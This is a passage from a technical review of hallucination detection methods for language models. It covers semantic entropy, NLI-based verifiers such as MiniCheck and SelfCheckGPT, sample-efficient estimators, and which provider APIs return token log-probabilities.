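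Program length could explain part of this, because their entropy formula adds up the surprisals of all the tokens in a program without dividing by the number of tokens. But it probably doesn't explain all of it. In a related test, they put 30 sampled answers into a single prompt and took the model's average surprisal per token, which is low when the answers resemble one another. That measure corrects for length, and it also got worse on HumanEval as models got larger.

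Entropy over strings treats every difference in wording as a difference in meaning. Correct programs that look different are an extreme case, but the problem affects ordinary answers too. In the Australian example, 0.46 of the 1.07 nats comes from the choice between "Sydney" and "It's Sydney", which give the same answer.

### Semantic entropy

Kuhn and colleagues' reply to this objection was to keep the entropy but compute it over meanings. Their method has four steps:

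1. Sample several answers to the question.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each entails the other.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group.
4. Compute the entropy of the group probabilities.

If $c$ is a group of answers with one meaning, semantic entropy is

$$SE(x)=-\sum_{c}p(c\mid x)\,\ln p(c\mid x),\qquad p(c\mid x)=\sum_{s\in c}p(s\mid x)$$

In the example, "Sydney" and "It's Sydney" merge into a group with a probability of 0.70, "Canberra" keeps its 0.30, and the entropy falls from 1.07 to 0.61 nats. A similar example in the paper shows why grouping matters for detection. A model asked for the capital of France gives three answers with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. If they are "Paris", "Rome" and "London", the entropy is 0.94 with or without grouping. If they are "Paris", "It's Paris" and "London", semantic entropy is only 0.33, but the entropy over strings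 is still 0.94, so it can't be used to distinguish the uncertain model from the nearly certain one.

An NLI model groups the answers by meaning. It establishes that "Sydney" and "It's Sydney" make the same claim, but nothing in the procedure checks that claim against a source or the facts. A model that gave "Canberra" 0.70 and "Sydney" 0.30 would have the same semantic entropy of 0.61. The NLI model can also be replaced, and in later work Farquhar and colleagues sometimes asked a general-purpose language model instead whether two answers meant the same thing.

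### How the grouping works, and where it fails

Kuhn and colleagues compared answers using a version of DeBERTa, a language model much smaller than the generator. This version was trained on MNLI, a large set of sentence pairs with entailment labels. The program puts the question before each answer, because "Paris" alone is not a claim, so it cannot entail "The capital of France is Paris". The model then labels each pair of answers in both directions, and the program merges them only if both labels are "entailment".

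To reduce the number of comparisons, the method checks each new answer against only the first member of each existing group. Without this shortcut, ten answers could require checking 45 pairs, each twice. The shortcut assumes that if answer A means the same as B, and B the same as C, then A means the same as C. A fallible classifier's judgments may not follow this rule, so the groups can depend on the order of the answers. Kuhn and colleagues saw no noticeable harm from this when they inspected the output.

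The grouping is strict because it requires entailment in both directions. When asked for the launch date of the broadcaster BSkyB's digital service, Llama 2 answered 1 October 1998 in some samples and only 1998 in others. The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the method formed two groups and flagged a correct answer as a confabulation. The method can also merge answers that should stay separate. In their blog post, Farquhar and colleagues describe a question about which organ encephalitis inflames, where the system grouped "brain" with "central nervous system". They advise anyone deploying the method to check the grouping on examples from their own application.

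Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 outputs per dataset by hand to measure how often the grouping goes wrong. The classifier agreed with their labels 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA (an appendix gives 95.3%). These are short answers from an older base model, and longer answers are harder to match.

The benefit of grouping also varies with the kind of answer. In the 2023 experiments, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.828 on TriviaQA, against 0.802 for length-normalised entropy over strings, and 0.767 against 0.753 on CoQA. The gap was much larger in the 2024 paper, at 0.790 against 0.691, averaged over 30 combinations of model and task. The 2024 experiments used sentence-length answers, which can be paraphrased in far more ways than one-word replies. Semantic entropy also scored higher than P(True) in both papers.

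The method also changed between the two papers. The formula printed in 2023 averages the surprisals of the groups with equal weight, so the rarer answer in the Australian example would count as much as the more common one, giving 0.78 nats. The 2024 version weights each group by its share of the probability and gives 0.61. Farquhar and colleagues say this change greatly improved their results, and that they also fixed bugs that had made the 2023 scores much worse than they should have been. Comparing the two gaps therefore doesn't isolate the effect of longer answers.

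### Counting instead of weighing

The standard version needs the probability of each sampled answer. When the interface does not provide these, Farquhar and colleagues replace each group's probability with the share of samples that fall into it. Seven samples for Sydney and three for Canberra give shares of 0.7 and 0.3, and the same entropy of 0.61 nats. This version, which they call discrete semantic entropy, did about as well as the standard one in their tests. The *OpenHalDet* benchmark similarly weights all samples equally if the probabilities are missing or invalid.

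Farquhar and colleagues used the count-based version to check 150 factual claims extracted from biographies that GPT-4 had written of 21 people. For each claim, the system generates questions that the claim could answer, has GPT-4 answer each question three times, and computes the entropy over the new answers and the original claim. Resampling whole sentences would not have worked, because the model might describe someone's family in one sample and their profession in the next. Each claim's score is the average entropy over its questions, so the system can mark some claims in a paragraph as doubtful and others as reliable.

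Counting tends to underestimate entropy when samples are few, because it gives no weight to meanings that have not appeared yet. In the Australian example, three samples all agree 37% of the time, and the estimate is then zero. The average estimate is 0.40 nats with three samples and 0.56 with ten, while the true value is 0.61. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) corrects for this by estimating how many meanings the generator could produce, including unseen ones, and adjusting the entropy accordingly. The correction made estimates from small samples more accurate and improved detection of wrong answers.

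### Samples need variety

Entropy can only detect uncertainty that shows up in the samples, so the sampling settings matter, especially temperature. A higher temperature makes the generator's choices more varied. Kuhn and colleagues got the best AUROC on both datasets at a temperature of 0.5. Lower temperatures produced too little variety, and higher ones produced too many bad answers. At 1.5, many of the answers on CoQA were nonsensical combinations of words from the passage, the accuracy of the grouping fell to 61%, and plain length-normalised entropy did better than semantic entropy. Kadavath and colleagues had sampled at a temperature of 1, which Kuhn and colleagues think made entropy look weaker than it is.

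Post-training may reduce the variety further. According to *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026), instruction-tuned models may give answers with nearly the same meaning even when they are uncertain, so entropy is close to zero for right and wrong answers alike. This is a serious worry because most deployed models have had such training, and drawing more samples would do little to help. Entropy can still be useful after such training, since Farquhar and colleagues' average of 0.790 came entirely from chat or instruction-tuned versions of Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. However, those models date from 2023, and later ones have often gone through much heavier reinforcement learning.

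### Getting by with fewer samples

Kadavath and colleagues used 200 samples, but later estimates of how many are enough are much lower. Kuhn and colleagues tried up to 20 on CoQA and found no significant gain beyond ten. Farquhar and colleagues also used ten, but write in their blog post that about five is plenty. Using fewer samples saves compute because the generator must produce a full answer for each one.

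*Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian, 2025) uses a Bayesian estimator to get more information from each sample. The estimator averages the entropies of all the distributions over meanings that could have produced the samples, rather than treating the observed shares as the true ones. To weight these distributions, it gives each possible meaning a small imaginary count and adds the real counts, which yields a Dirichlet distribution. Suppose there are two possible meanings, each with an imaginary count of one, and the first sample is "Sydney". Counting alone gives an entropy of zero, as it does after any single sample. The Bayesian estimate is 0.50 nats, because one answer is weak evidence of what the next will be.

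The estimator then uses the probabilities of the sampled answers to rule out some candidate distributions. If the model gave the string "Sydney" a probability of 0.45, the meaning "Sydney" must have a probability of at least 0.45. If "It's Sydney" is also sampled, with a probability of 0.25, that minimum rises to 0.70. Even a single sample is therefore informative. If an answer has a probability of 0.99, all the alternatives together have at most 0.01, so the entropy must be close to zero.

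The number of possible meanings is unknown in practice, so Ciosek and colleagues use 200 prompts for each combination of model and dataset to estimate how it varies. These prompts don't need labels for right and wrong answers, but the estimator requires some fitting to the task, so it is not strictly zero-shot. The number of samples can also vary by question, with sampling continuing until the uncertainty about the entropy is small enough.

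They tested it on Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral Small 24B with four sets of questions, using 800 test prompts in each case. Averaging their published AUROC scores over the twelve combinations gives:

| Estimator of semantic entropy | 2 samples | 5 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 0.749 | 0.781 |
| Count-based | 0.677 | 0.765 |
| Probability-weighted | 0.696 | 0.745 |
| Probability-weighted, length-normalised | 0.685 | 0.765 |

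The Bayesian estimator has a clear lead with two samples and a small one with five. Ciosek and colleagues report that it needs, on average, 59% as many samples as the earlier estimators to reach the same AUROC. In the last two rows, length normalisation slightly lowers the average with two samples and raises it with five, so its value remains unsettled.

Their estimator was often competitive even with one sample, when there is nothing to group. Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, go further and drop sampling altogether. The model produces one greedy answer, and the program finds the first token that carries content, skipping spaces, punctuation and prefixes such as "Answer:". It then takes the 100 likeliest tokens at that position, rescales their probabilities to add up to one and computes their entropy $H$. First-token confidence is

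$$\varphi=1-\frac{H}{\ln 100}$$

$\varphi$ is 1 when a single token has all the probability and 0 when all 100 are equally likely. The idea is that the first token of a short factual answer usually determines which name the model gives, so most of the uncertainty is already visible there. This is token-level entropy, so it has the weakness described above. If the Australian answers begin with "Sydney", "It" and "Canberra", $H$ is 1.07 nats, which includes uncertainty about wording, and $\varphi$ is 0.77.

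Gabriel and Wang compared first-token confidence with semantic agreement, the share of samples whose meaning matches the greedy answer. They tested three instruction-tuned models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA and PopQA, two sets of short factual questions. The average AUROC was 0.820 for first-token confidence and 0.793 for semantic agreement. Semantic agreement requires the greedy answer, ten more samples and an NLI model, so first-token confidence uses roughly one eleventh of the computation for generating answers. The difference in AUROC was statistically significant in only three of the six combinations of model and dataset, so Gabriel and Wang claim only that first-token confidence matches the sampling method. Combining the two scores raised AUROC by just 0.021 on average, which suggests that they mostly detect the same uncertainty.

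Another baseline counted a sample as agreeing only if its text matched the greedy answer exactly, apart from minor formatting. It averaged 0.791, practically the same as the version with NLI grouping, so there was little paraphrase for the grouping to remove in answers of a word or two. The result is not evidence about long answers, where a first token such as "The" barely narrows down the answer. First-token confidence also needs access to token probabilities, and a model that is confidently wrong from its first token will still get a high score.

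## The case for NLI verifiers, which test an answer with a separate model

P(True) and predictive entropy are both computed from the generator's own probabilities, so a wrong answer that the generator gives with high confidence can pass either check. An NLI verifier uses a separate model to compare the answer with a second piece of text.

### From two texts to three probabilities

An NLI model takes the premise and the hypothesis as one input, computes a logit for each of its three labels, and converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one. If the premise is "The capital of Australia is Canberra", a good classifier should label "Australia has a capital" as entailment, "Canberra has cold winters" as neutral and "The capital of Australia is Sydney" as contradiction.

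Short answers need the question in front of them, as in semantic entropy, because "Sydney" alone does not contradict "Canberra". For multiple-choice answers, Li and colleagues replace the option letter with the option's text, because nothing can entail or contradict "B".

The NLI label describes only how the two texts relate, so what a verifier can detect depends on where the premise comes from. If the generator repeats a false answer, that answer can fail when the premise is evidence but pass when the premise is another of the generator's samples. Papers call both methods NLI verification.

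### Documents as premises

Evidence-based NLI developed largely in summarisation research, where the source document is always available. SummaC (2022) applied NLI models to summaries and their sources. The TRUE benchmark appeared the same year, along with a large entailment model, and AlignScore followed in 2023 with a smaller model trained on 4.7 million examples. In *MiniCheck*, Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024) compared these systems with their own checker and with general-purpose language models.

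Their benchmark, LLM-AggreFact, combined ten sets of claims that human annotators had labelled as supported or unsupported by a given document. The measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims that the checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it catches. Guessing gives 50%. The costs below are for the whole test set of about 13,000 claims.

| Checker | Parameters | Training examples | Cost | Balanced accuracy |
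|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC (zero-shot version) | 60 million | 371,000 | $0.85 | 67.9% |
| T5 model from TRUE | 11 billion | 1.7 million | $7.39 | 61.0% |
| AlignScore | 355 million | 4.7 million | $0.20 | 70.4% |
| MiniCheck (largest version) | 770 million | 35,000 | $0.24 | 74.7% |
| GPT-4 | not published | not published | $107 | 75.3% |

MiniCheck scored within a point of GPT-4 at less than 1/400 of the cost. Its advantage over older checkers came mainly from its training data. Tang, Laban and Durrett tested a model of the same architecture and size trained only on ANLI, a standard set of difficult entailment examples, and it scored 61.4%, more than 13 points below MiniCheck.

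The new data came from two procedures. In the first, GPT-3.5 split a claim into single facts. For each fact, GPT-4 wrote two sentences that establish it only when combined, then wrote a document containing the sentences for all the facts. For "Canberra is the capital of Australia", the pair might be "Australia's parliament meets in Canberra" and "The parliament meets in the national capital". Leaving out either sentence produces a very similar document that no longer supports the claim. The second procedure removed sentences from documents written by people. Together, the two procedures produced 14,000 examples, and the other 21,000 came from ANLI.

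One response can require many checks, so each check should take little compute. Tang, Laban and Durrett cite a study of biographies of 110 to 150 words that each contained 26 to 41 facts. Comparing every fact with five documents takes 130 to 205 checks per biography. They also found that splitting claims into facts before checking them multiplied the compute required by two to four without consistently improving accuracy, and MiniCheck's accuracy fell by 1.4 points.

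### Small checkers against large judges in 2026

The benchmark has since gained an eleventh dataset, and larger models now lead its public ranking. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, November 2026) listed the top five published systems, all "decision models", which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of generating text. Nimble-v4-max, with 27 billion parameters, was first at 79.5%. On the ten original datasets it averages 78.4%, less than four points above the 2024 score, though it is about 35 times the size of MiniCheck.

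General-purpose models do not clearly do better. Hobbs and Hinson tested an unnamed frontier model on 2,992 of the claims, and it scored 79.6%. GauntletScore, which combines that model with two decision models, scored 80.0% on the same claims, a difference well within the margin of error. Hobbs and Hinson sell GauntletScore, but they froze it before the test and published its prediction for every claim.

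Do Rosario and Atef (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification*, compared the costs of two systems. They gave 495 claims, 45 from each of 11 datasets, to a commercial decision model called Jev and to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Jev scored 73.3% at $0.048 per thousand claims, and Astra scored 73.8% at $8.93, or 187 times as much. With more reasoning effort, Astra's cost rose to $10.70 and its score improved by 0.3 points. The sample is small, and the 95% interval for the difference between the two systems' scores runs from 5.6 points in Astra's favour to 4.5 in Jev's.

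Jev and Astra differed more in their errors than in their scores. Jev accepted 46 of the 198 unsupported claims (23.2%) and Astra accepted 28 (14.1%), a statistically significant difference, but Astra also rejected more supported claims. Hobbs and Hinson found the same pattern. On their sample, one of the decision models accepted 89.5% of supported claims and caught 67.8% of unsupported ones, while both figures were close to 80% for the frontier model.

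Suppose 100 of 1,000 claims are unsupported. At these rates, the decision model would pass 32 of the unsupported claims and wrongly reject about 95 supported ones. The frontier model would pass only 20 or 21 but wrongly reject 183. Which model is better depends on whether a missed error or a false alarm is worse, and balanced accuracy doesn't account for that.

This evidence favours inexpensive specialised checkers, but it is weaker for classical NLI models with fewer than a billion parameters. Jev is not one of these. Do Rosario and Atef also ran MiniCheck on their claims, but excluded it because their version scored far below the other systems and they could not tell whether the model or their adaptation caused the low score.

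### Other samples as premises

When no document is available, the generator can supply the premises. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, draw further answers to the same prompt and measure how strongly each contradicts the answer under test. If $r$ is a sentence from that answer and $S^1,\dots,S^N$ are the samples, its score is the mean probability of contradiction:

$$S_{\text{NLI}}(r)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}P(\text{contradict}\mid r,S^n)$$

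Suppose a model answers "Sydney" when asked for Australia's capital. Seven of ten samples agree, each with a contradiction probability of 0.02, and three name Canberra, each with a probability of 0.95. The score is (7 × 0.02 + 3 × 0.95) / 10 = 0.30, so the answer looks fairly safe. With the same samples, "Canberra" would score 0.67, so the verifier would rate the wrong answer as safer than the right one. If the premise were instead a reference sentence naming Canberra, "Sydney" might get a contradiction probability of 0.97.

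Unlike semantic entropy, this score belongs to a particular answer. In a longer response, it can also point to a particular sentence.

Manakul and colleagues ignore the neutral label when they compute the probability of contradiction. With $z_c$ and $z_e$ as the logits for contradiction and entailment,

$$P(\text{contradict}\mid r,S^n)=\frac{e^{z_c}}{e^{z_e}+e^{z_c}}=\sigma(z_c-z_e)$$

Dropping the neutral label can turn a neutral result into a high contradiction score. Suppose a sample does not mention the capital, and the classifier gives neutral a logit of 3, contradiction 0 and entailment −2. The probability of contradiction is 0.05 with all three labels and 0.88 without neutral. Li and colleagues keep all three labels in their version of the method, so the same pair of texts could score very differently in the two implementations. The versions also differ in how they score a whole response.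 Manakul and colleagues average the sentence scores, while Li and colleagues take the highest, so one high-scoring sentence is enough to flag a long answer.

Manakul and colleagues tested the method on 238 Wikipedia-style passages by GPT-3, mostly about people. Human annotators judged 73% of the 1,908 sentences to be at least partly inaccurate. The researchers drew 20 samples per passage and measured the area under the precision-recall curve, for which guessing scores the share of sentences in the target class:

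| Method | Finding inaccurate sentences | Finding accurate sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 73.0 | 27.0 |
| GPT-3's average token surprisal | 83.2 | 54.0 |
| NLI against 20 samples | 92.5 | 66.1 |
| NLI against a Wikipedia paragraph | 91.2 | 71.6 |
| ChatGPT in place of the NLI model, 20 samples | 93.4 | 67.1 |

The small classifier did nearly as well as ChatGPT at comparing samples, so the researchers considered it the most practical version. A real reference paragraph helped to identify accurate sentences but was slightly worse than samples for finding inaccurate ones. Sampling worked so well that most of GPT-3's errors in these passages must have changed between samples. The passages come from one older model, and newer models may make different kinds of errors.

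### Asking again with "I am not sure"

Generating twenty samples takes a lot of compute, so Joo, Min and colleagues (2025) replace them with one extra answer in *Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression*. The generator first answers normally. It then gets the same question followed by the start of an answer, such as "I am not sure but it could be", and completes the sentence. An NLI model compares the two answers, each preceded by the question, and the score is the contradiction logit minus the entailment logit. For a single pair, this ranks answers in the same order as the SelfCheckGPT formula, which applies a sigmoid to the same difference.

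The idea is that the new opening changes a guessed answer more often than one based on knowledge. Joo and colleagues first tested this on GPT-3 with about 1,000 questions from each of the HotpotQA and NQ-open datasets. On HotpotQA, 88% of the correct answers and 45% of the wrong ones stayed consistent after the uncertain opening. On NQ-open, the figures were 90% and 43%.

They then measured AUROC on 5,949 HotpotQA questions and 3,610 from NQ-open:

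| Method | HotpotQA | NQ-open |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.665 | 0.638 |
| SelfCheckGPT with NLI, 8 samples | 0.730 | 0.681 |
| One extra answer, "I am not sure but it could be" | 0.727 | 0.741 |
| One extra answer, "It must be" | 0.746 | 0.723 |

Generating one extra answer worked as well as or better than drawing eight samples, and it takes less computation. However, the confident opening worked about as well as the uncertain one, so the benefit probably comes from changing the prompt at all rather than from expressing doubt. All the results come from a single old model, and more than 40% of its wrong answers persisted with the uncertain opening.

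The NLI model can also compare answers incorrectly. When asked what lies 25 miles south of Groom Lake, GPT-3 answered "Rachel, NV" and then, after the uncertain opening, "Las Vegas, Nevada". The NLI model scored these as strongly consistent (−6.70). "Rachel" was the reference answer, so the verifier accepted a correct answer only because the NLI model had missed an obvious disagreement.

### What a separate judge adds

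The case for a separate NLI model is clearest when the generator repeats the same wrong answer. Predictive entropy misses these errors, and P(True) catches them only if the generator assigns its own answer a low probability of being true. NLI that compares the answer with other samples misses them too, with a score of about 0.02 if every sample names Sydney as the capital of Australia. Given a suitable reference sentence, an NLI classifier can catch the error without having learned the capital, because it only has to detect that the answer contradicts the reference.

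Using a separate classifier helps because it did not produce the answer and so has no bias toward its own output. This is not enough alone, since a sample-based check still takes its premises from the generator. Outside evidence adds information that the generator may lack. The classifier needs only text, so it can check answers from a closed model, and its scale does not change when the generator is trained further.

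In the MiniCheck results, a model with under a billion parameters compared claims with documents about as well as GPT-4 could, so this argument holds in practice as well as in theory. Comparing a claim with a document is easier than answering the question, but only if someone has already found the right document.

### When the passage is missing, wrong or silent

LLM-AggreFact supplies a document with every claim, and Hobbs and Hinson switched off their system's web search for the test. The scores above therefore measure how well a checker compares texts, without accounting for how often a search finds the right text. If a search found a decisive passage for 80% of true answers, and the checker accepted 89% of supported claims, the verifier would confirm only about 71% of true answers on good evidence.

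Searching more widely creates a different risk, because MiniCheck accepts a claim if any one of the retrieved documents supports it. If each of five irrelevant passages had an independent 5% chance of appearing to support a false claim, the claim would pass 23% of the time. Even a perfect classifier could confidently accept a false claim if a retrieved passage is wrong.

Often the passage doesn't address a statement, and the right label is then neutral even if the statement is true. LLM-AggreFact counts such statements as unsupported, and MiniCheck's training merged neutral and contradiction into one "unsupported" label because contradictions were rare in the benchmark. A single label suits a system that must stay within its sources. A verifier that checks facts about the world should keep the two labels separate, because a contradiction is a reason to reject an answer, while a neutral result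 is a reason to search again.

### Long documents, numbers and inference

Many NLI models have a short input limit. Li and colleagues cut the input to their classifier at 512 tokens, so a contradiction after that point has no effect on the score. Models that accept longer inputs are still less accurate on long documents. The two decision models that Hobbs and Hinson tested had a balanced accuracy of about 80% on documents under 200 words and between 74% and 75% on those of 800 words or more. The mix of datasets also changes with length, which may explain part of that drop.

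The weakness is worst on AggreFact-CNN, where the checker compares a summary of several sentences with a full news article. SummaC and AlignScore scored 51% and 52% there, barely better than guessing, and MiniCheck scored 70%. The two decision models caught 21 and 19 of the 57 unsupported summaries, while GauntletScore, which breaks a summary into parts, caught 33. Typical errors were a wrong time, a wrong quantity or two swapped sides in an otherwise accurate summary.

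Checking the parts separately can also make a verifier too strict. On WiCE, a set of Wikipedia claims with citations, GauntletScore accepted 71% of supported claims, while one of its decision models alone accepted 88%. In a sample of its errors, it often rejected fair paraphrases or claims with a trivial detail missing.

Hobbs and Hinson's results suggest that checking numbers with a fixed rule is harder than it looks. Their rule, which compared the numbers in a claim with those in its source, caught 29 unsupported claims and wrongly rejected 107 supported ones. Supported claims were far more common, so these were similar shares of each group (0.45% and 0.47%), and the rule gained almost nothing overall. These counts measure the rule, not the error rate of NLI models on numerical claims.

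Inference across sentences is difficult for a related reason, which is that no single sentence is enough to check the claim. Tang, Laban and Durrett give the example of a broadcast in which one speaker reports that airlines blame weather and labour problems for events beyond their control. An expert replies that he understands about the weather but not about labour. A summary that says experts disagree with the airlines about both is wrong about the weather, and a checker can detect the error only by combining the two speakers' remarks.

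Their synthetic data trains this skill directly. Further training on the 14,000 synthetic examples raised AlignScore's score from 70.4% to 72.7%. But the benchmark contains no claims that require evidence from widely separated passages or several documents, so neither figure measures how often checkers fail on longer chains of inference. MiniCheck usually checks a claim against one document at a time, so it would miss support that depends on two documents together unless the operator joined them into one input.

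### Text unlike the training data

An NLI model can do well on standard sentence pairs but poorly on the answers a verifier has to check. The T5 model from TRUE scored 87% on REVEAL, one of the datasets in LLM-AggreFact, but only 52% to 60% on seven of the other nine. Its 11 billion parameters did not make up for training data that differed from the claims it was tested on. MiniCheck was trained only on English data, and Tang, Laban and Durrett did not systematically test it in other languages.

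No approach has scored well on ExpertQA, which contains specialists' questions and long answers from language models. In 2024, GPT-4 scored 59.2% on it and MiniCheck scored 59.0%. Two years later, the six highest-ranked systems scored between 59.0% and 60.6%. The claims may be unusually hard, or the labels may be unreliable, and it is unclear from the scores alone which is true. Either way, an operator who checks specialist answers cannot assume that a verifier with a benchmark average near 80% will do as well on them.

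## What can be computed when only the text is visible, and at what cost

An NLI verifier works on any model's answers because it needs only their text. P(True) and predictive entropy, as defined so far, also need the generator's token probabilities, which not every provider supplies. Providers that supply them return log-probabilities for each token the model chose and sometimes for a few alternatives.

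### What the main providers return

The strongest closed models mostly return only text. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-6*, as of 22 October 2026, a request can ask for log-probabilities only if it sets the model's reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna offer that setting, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not, so the latter two return no token probabilities. The same rule applies to temperature, so an operator who samples Astra repeatedly cannot adjust how varied the samples are.

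The restriction on reasoning models is older than GPT-6. In the OpenAI forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a user writes that none of the company's reasoning models have returned log-probabilities since o1-preview. Access can be inconsistent even with reasoning turned off. Around March 2026, users in the thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* tested four models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4. All four returned the probability of the chosen token, but three produced a server error when users requested two or more alternatives. According to a later reply, GPT-5.4 had begun returning 20 alternatives, but its mini version still failed.

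Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* describes a layer that lets developers call Claude models with OpenAI's software. As of 23 October 2026, the layer ignored requests for log-probabilities and returned only one answer per request, so ten samples took ten requests. Anthropic recommends its native interface for features the layer lacks, such as citations and prompt caching, but does not list token probabilities among them.

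Google has changed its position on providing log-probabilities several times. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*, announced them for Gemini models on Vertex AI, Google's cloud service, in July 2025. That October, users reported in *Logprobs is not enabled for Gemini models* that their requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash had suddenly started failing. J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, later got log-probabilities from 2.5 Flash but not from Gemini 3.1 Pro or 3.6 Flash. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, another user reported that the preview versions of 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro had returned them until Vertex AI began rejecting the requests. Google's newer Interactions interface has no field for them. When LossFunctionary asked about this in *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*, a reply said the omission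 was intentional. A Google Cloud API reference still documents the field and mentions that a low log-probability can indicate a hallucination.

Forum posts are weaker evidence than documentation because they only show what particular users got on particular days. Still, they show that a verifier built on token probabilities can stop working even if its operator changes nothing. Someone who runs an open-weight model avoids this problem because every logit is available.

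### P(True) without the probability

These restrictions affect P(True) most because it is a token probability. If an interface returns only the chosen token's probability, the operator gets part of the score. For example, when a model replies "False" with a probability of 0.60, the probability of "True" is at most 0.40, but other tokens may account for some of that, so the split between the two labels is unknown. In January 2026, a user reported in *GPT-5.1/5.2* that log-probabilities came back empty when a request forced the reply into a fixed format. In that case, an operator could restrict the model to the two labels or read their probabilities, but not both.

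With text alone, the operator can ask for the verdict many times and count how often it is "True". If the true value is $p$ and the model gives $n$ independent verdicts, the standard error of the count-based estimate is

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Twenty verdicts estimate the 0.73 that the model gave "Sydney" earlier with a standard error of 0.10, and halving that error takes about eighty verdicts. An error of 0.10 is often too large to rank answers reliably. With "Canberra" at 0.88, twenty verdicts on each answer would put the two in the wrong order about 8% of the time and tie them another 8%.

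Sampling works worst when scores are close to 1, as they often are in tuned models. An answer with a P(True) of 0.993 gets "True" in all twenty samples 87% of the time, and an answer at 0.9999 almost always does, so the samples usually tie two answers that the exact probabilities would rank. A single yes-or-no verdict is even coarser. Its AUROC is only 0.65, counting ties as half, when calculated from the rates at which Gemma 3 27B accepted its right and wrong answers in the experiment by Kumaran and colleagues.

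A reasoning model writes out its reasoning before each verdict, so even a one-word reply can require hundreds of tokens. The share of "True" verdicts across samples also depends on how the reasoning varies between them. This share differs from the probability of a single token, so the accuracy figures for one-token P(True) do not apply to it.

Asking the model to state its confidence takes less computation. *OpenHalDet* tested this method, and the statement averaged about three tokens. On Llama 3.2 3B it was the weakest of the four text-only methods, with an average AUROC of 0.580, compared with 0.679 for sample-based NLI. On Llama 3.3 70B it was the best of the four on five of seven datasets. Larger models may therefore state their confidence more usefully, although this evidence comes from only one larger model. A self-evaluation score based on the probability of the "False" label still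 outperformed stated confidence on five of those seven datasets, so it is probably the better choice for an operator who can read that probability.

### Entropy and NLI from text alone

Predictive entropy requires less access to token probabilities than P(True) because its basic estimator needs only the probability of each chosen token. The partial access that users found in GPT-5.2 would have allowed an entropy estimate but not an exact P(True).

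Without probabilities, the count-based form of semantic entropy still works, but it can take fewer values than the weighted form. Ten samples allow only 42 combinations of group sizes, from one group of ten to ten groups of one, so there are at most 42 possible scores. The Bayesian estimator by Ciosek and colleagues also loses some of its advantage, because it relies partly on the probabilities of the sampled answers.

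Both forms of NLI can be computed in full from the text alone, because the probabilities in an NLI score come from the classifier, which the operator can run locally. However, the samples for sample-based NLI can vary only as much as the interface allows.

### Entropy from the top few tokens

Some interfaces return the probabilities of a few likely tokens at each position, which is enough for a detector that needs no further samples. Moslonka, Garnier and colleagues (2025) designed such a detector in *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate*. They call the setting black-box, but it is gray-box by the definitions used here because the detector requires probabilities.

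For each token in the answer, the detector takes the $K$ likeliest candidates and adds up their contributions to the entropy. The entropy production rate (EPR) is the average over the $L$ tokens of the answer:

$$\mathrm{EPR}_K=-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L}\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_{k,j}\log_2 p_{k,j}$$

Here $p_{k,j}$ is the probability of the $k$-th likeliest token at position $j$, and the entropy is in bits. First-token confidence uses the same kind of entropy, but at one position only. Averaging over all positions avoids having to choose the right token, but positions with little uncertainty lower the average. In the Australian example, all the uncertainty is at the first token, where the entropy is 1.54 bits. "Sydney" has one token and scores 1.54, while "It's Sydney" has three and scores 0.51, although the uncertainty about the capital is the same.

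Ignoring the less likely tokens changes the entropy very little. In 180,000 tokens from Mistral Small 3.1, a 24-billion-parameter model, the median probability outside the top ten was below 0.0001. The model sampled from its 50 most likely tokens, so the top ten left out 40 candidates. Even if those 40 shared that probability equally, they would add less than 0.002 bits to the entropy. The sampling temperature also has little effect. Moslonka and colleagues note that OpenAI's interface and vLLM, a common program for running open models, typically compute log-probabilities before applying the temperature. When they lowered the temperature from 1.0 to 0.6 on Falcon3 10B, AUROC changed by less than a point.

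A weighted version gives each of the $K$ ranks its own weight and adds a second set of weights for the largest contribution at each rank anywhere in the answer. A single point of high uncertainty can therefore affect the score even when the rest of the answer has low uncertainty. The weights come from a logistic regression on answers labelled right or wrong, so this version is supervised. The comparison below gives the average AUROC over four instruction-tuned models of 8 to 24 billion parameters, with $K=15$. The SelfCheckGPT variant compares texts using BERTScore, which measures similarity of wording and meaning, instead of NLI.

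| Task | SelfCheckGPT, 10 samples | EPR | Weighted EPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers, TriviaQA | 0.754 | 0.774 | 0.843 |
| Wrong answers, WebQuestions | 0.641 | 0.653 | 0.693 |
| Missing context, financial report | 0.694 | 0.820 | 0.869 |

The plain version did slightly better than drawing ten samples on both sets of questions, and computing a score took about 80 microseconds, compared with at least ten seconds for SelfCheckGPT. The weighted version was trained only on TriviaQA but stayed ahead on the other two tasks. For the third, smaller task, Moslonka and colleagues wrote 50 questions about an 81-page company report and had the models answer with and without the relevant pages. The detector had to identify the answers given without the pages. This helps decide when to search again, but an answer given without the pages can still be correct.

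Performance levelled off at around eight to ten candidates per token, well within the 20 that OpenAI's interface allowed at the time. But the researchers tested no closed models, and by October 2026 OpenAI's strongest models no longer return the required token probabilities. The method also flags uncertainty about style, especially at the start of an answer, and misses confident errors.

### Borrowing another model's probabilities

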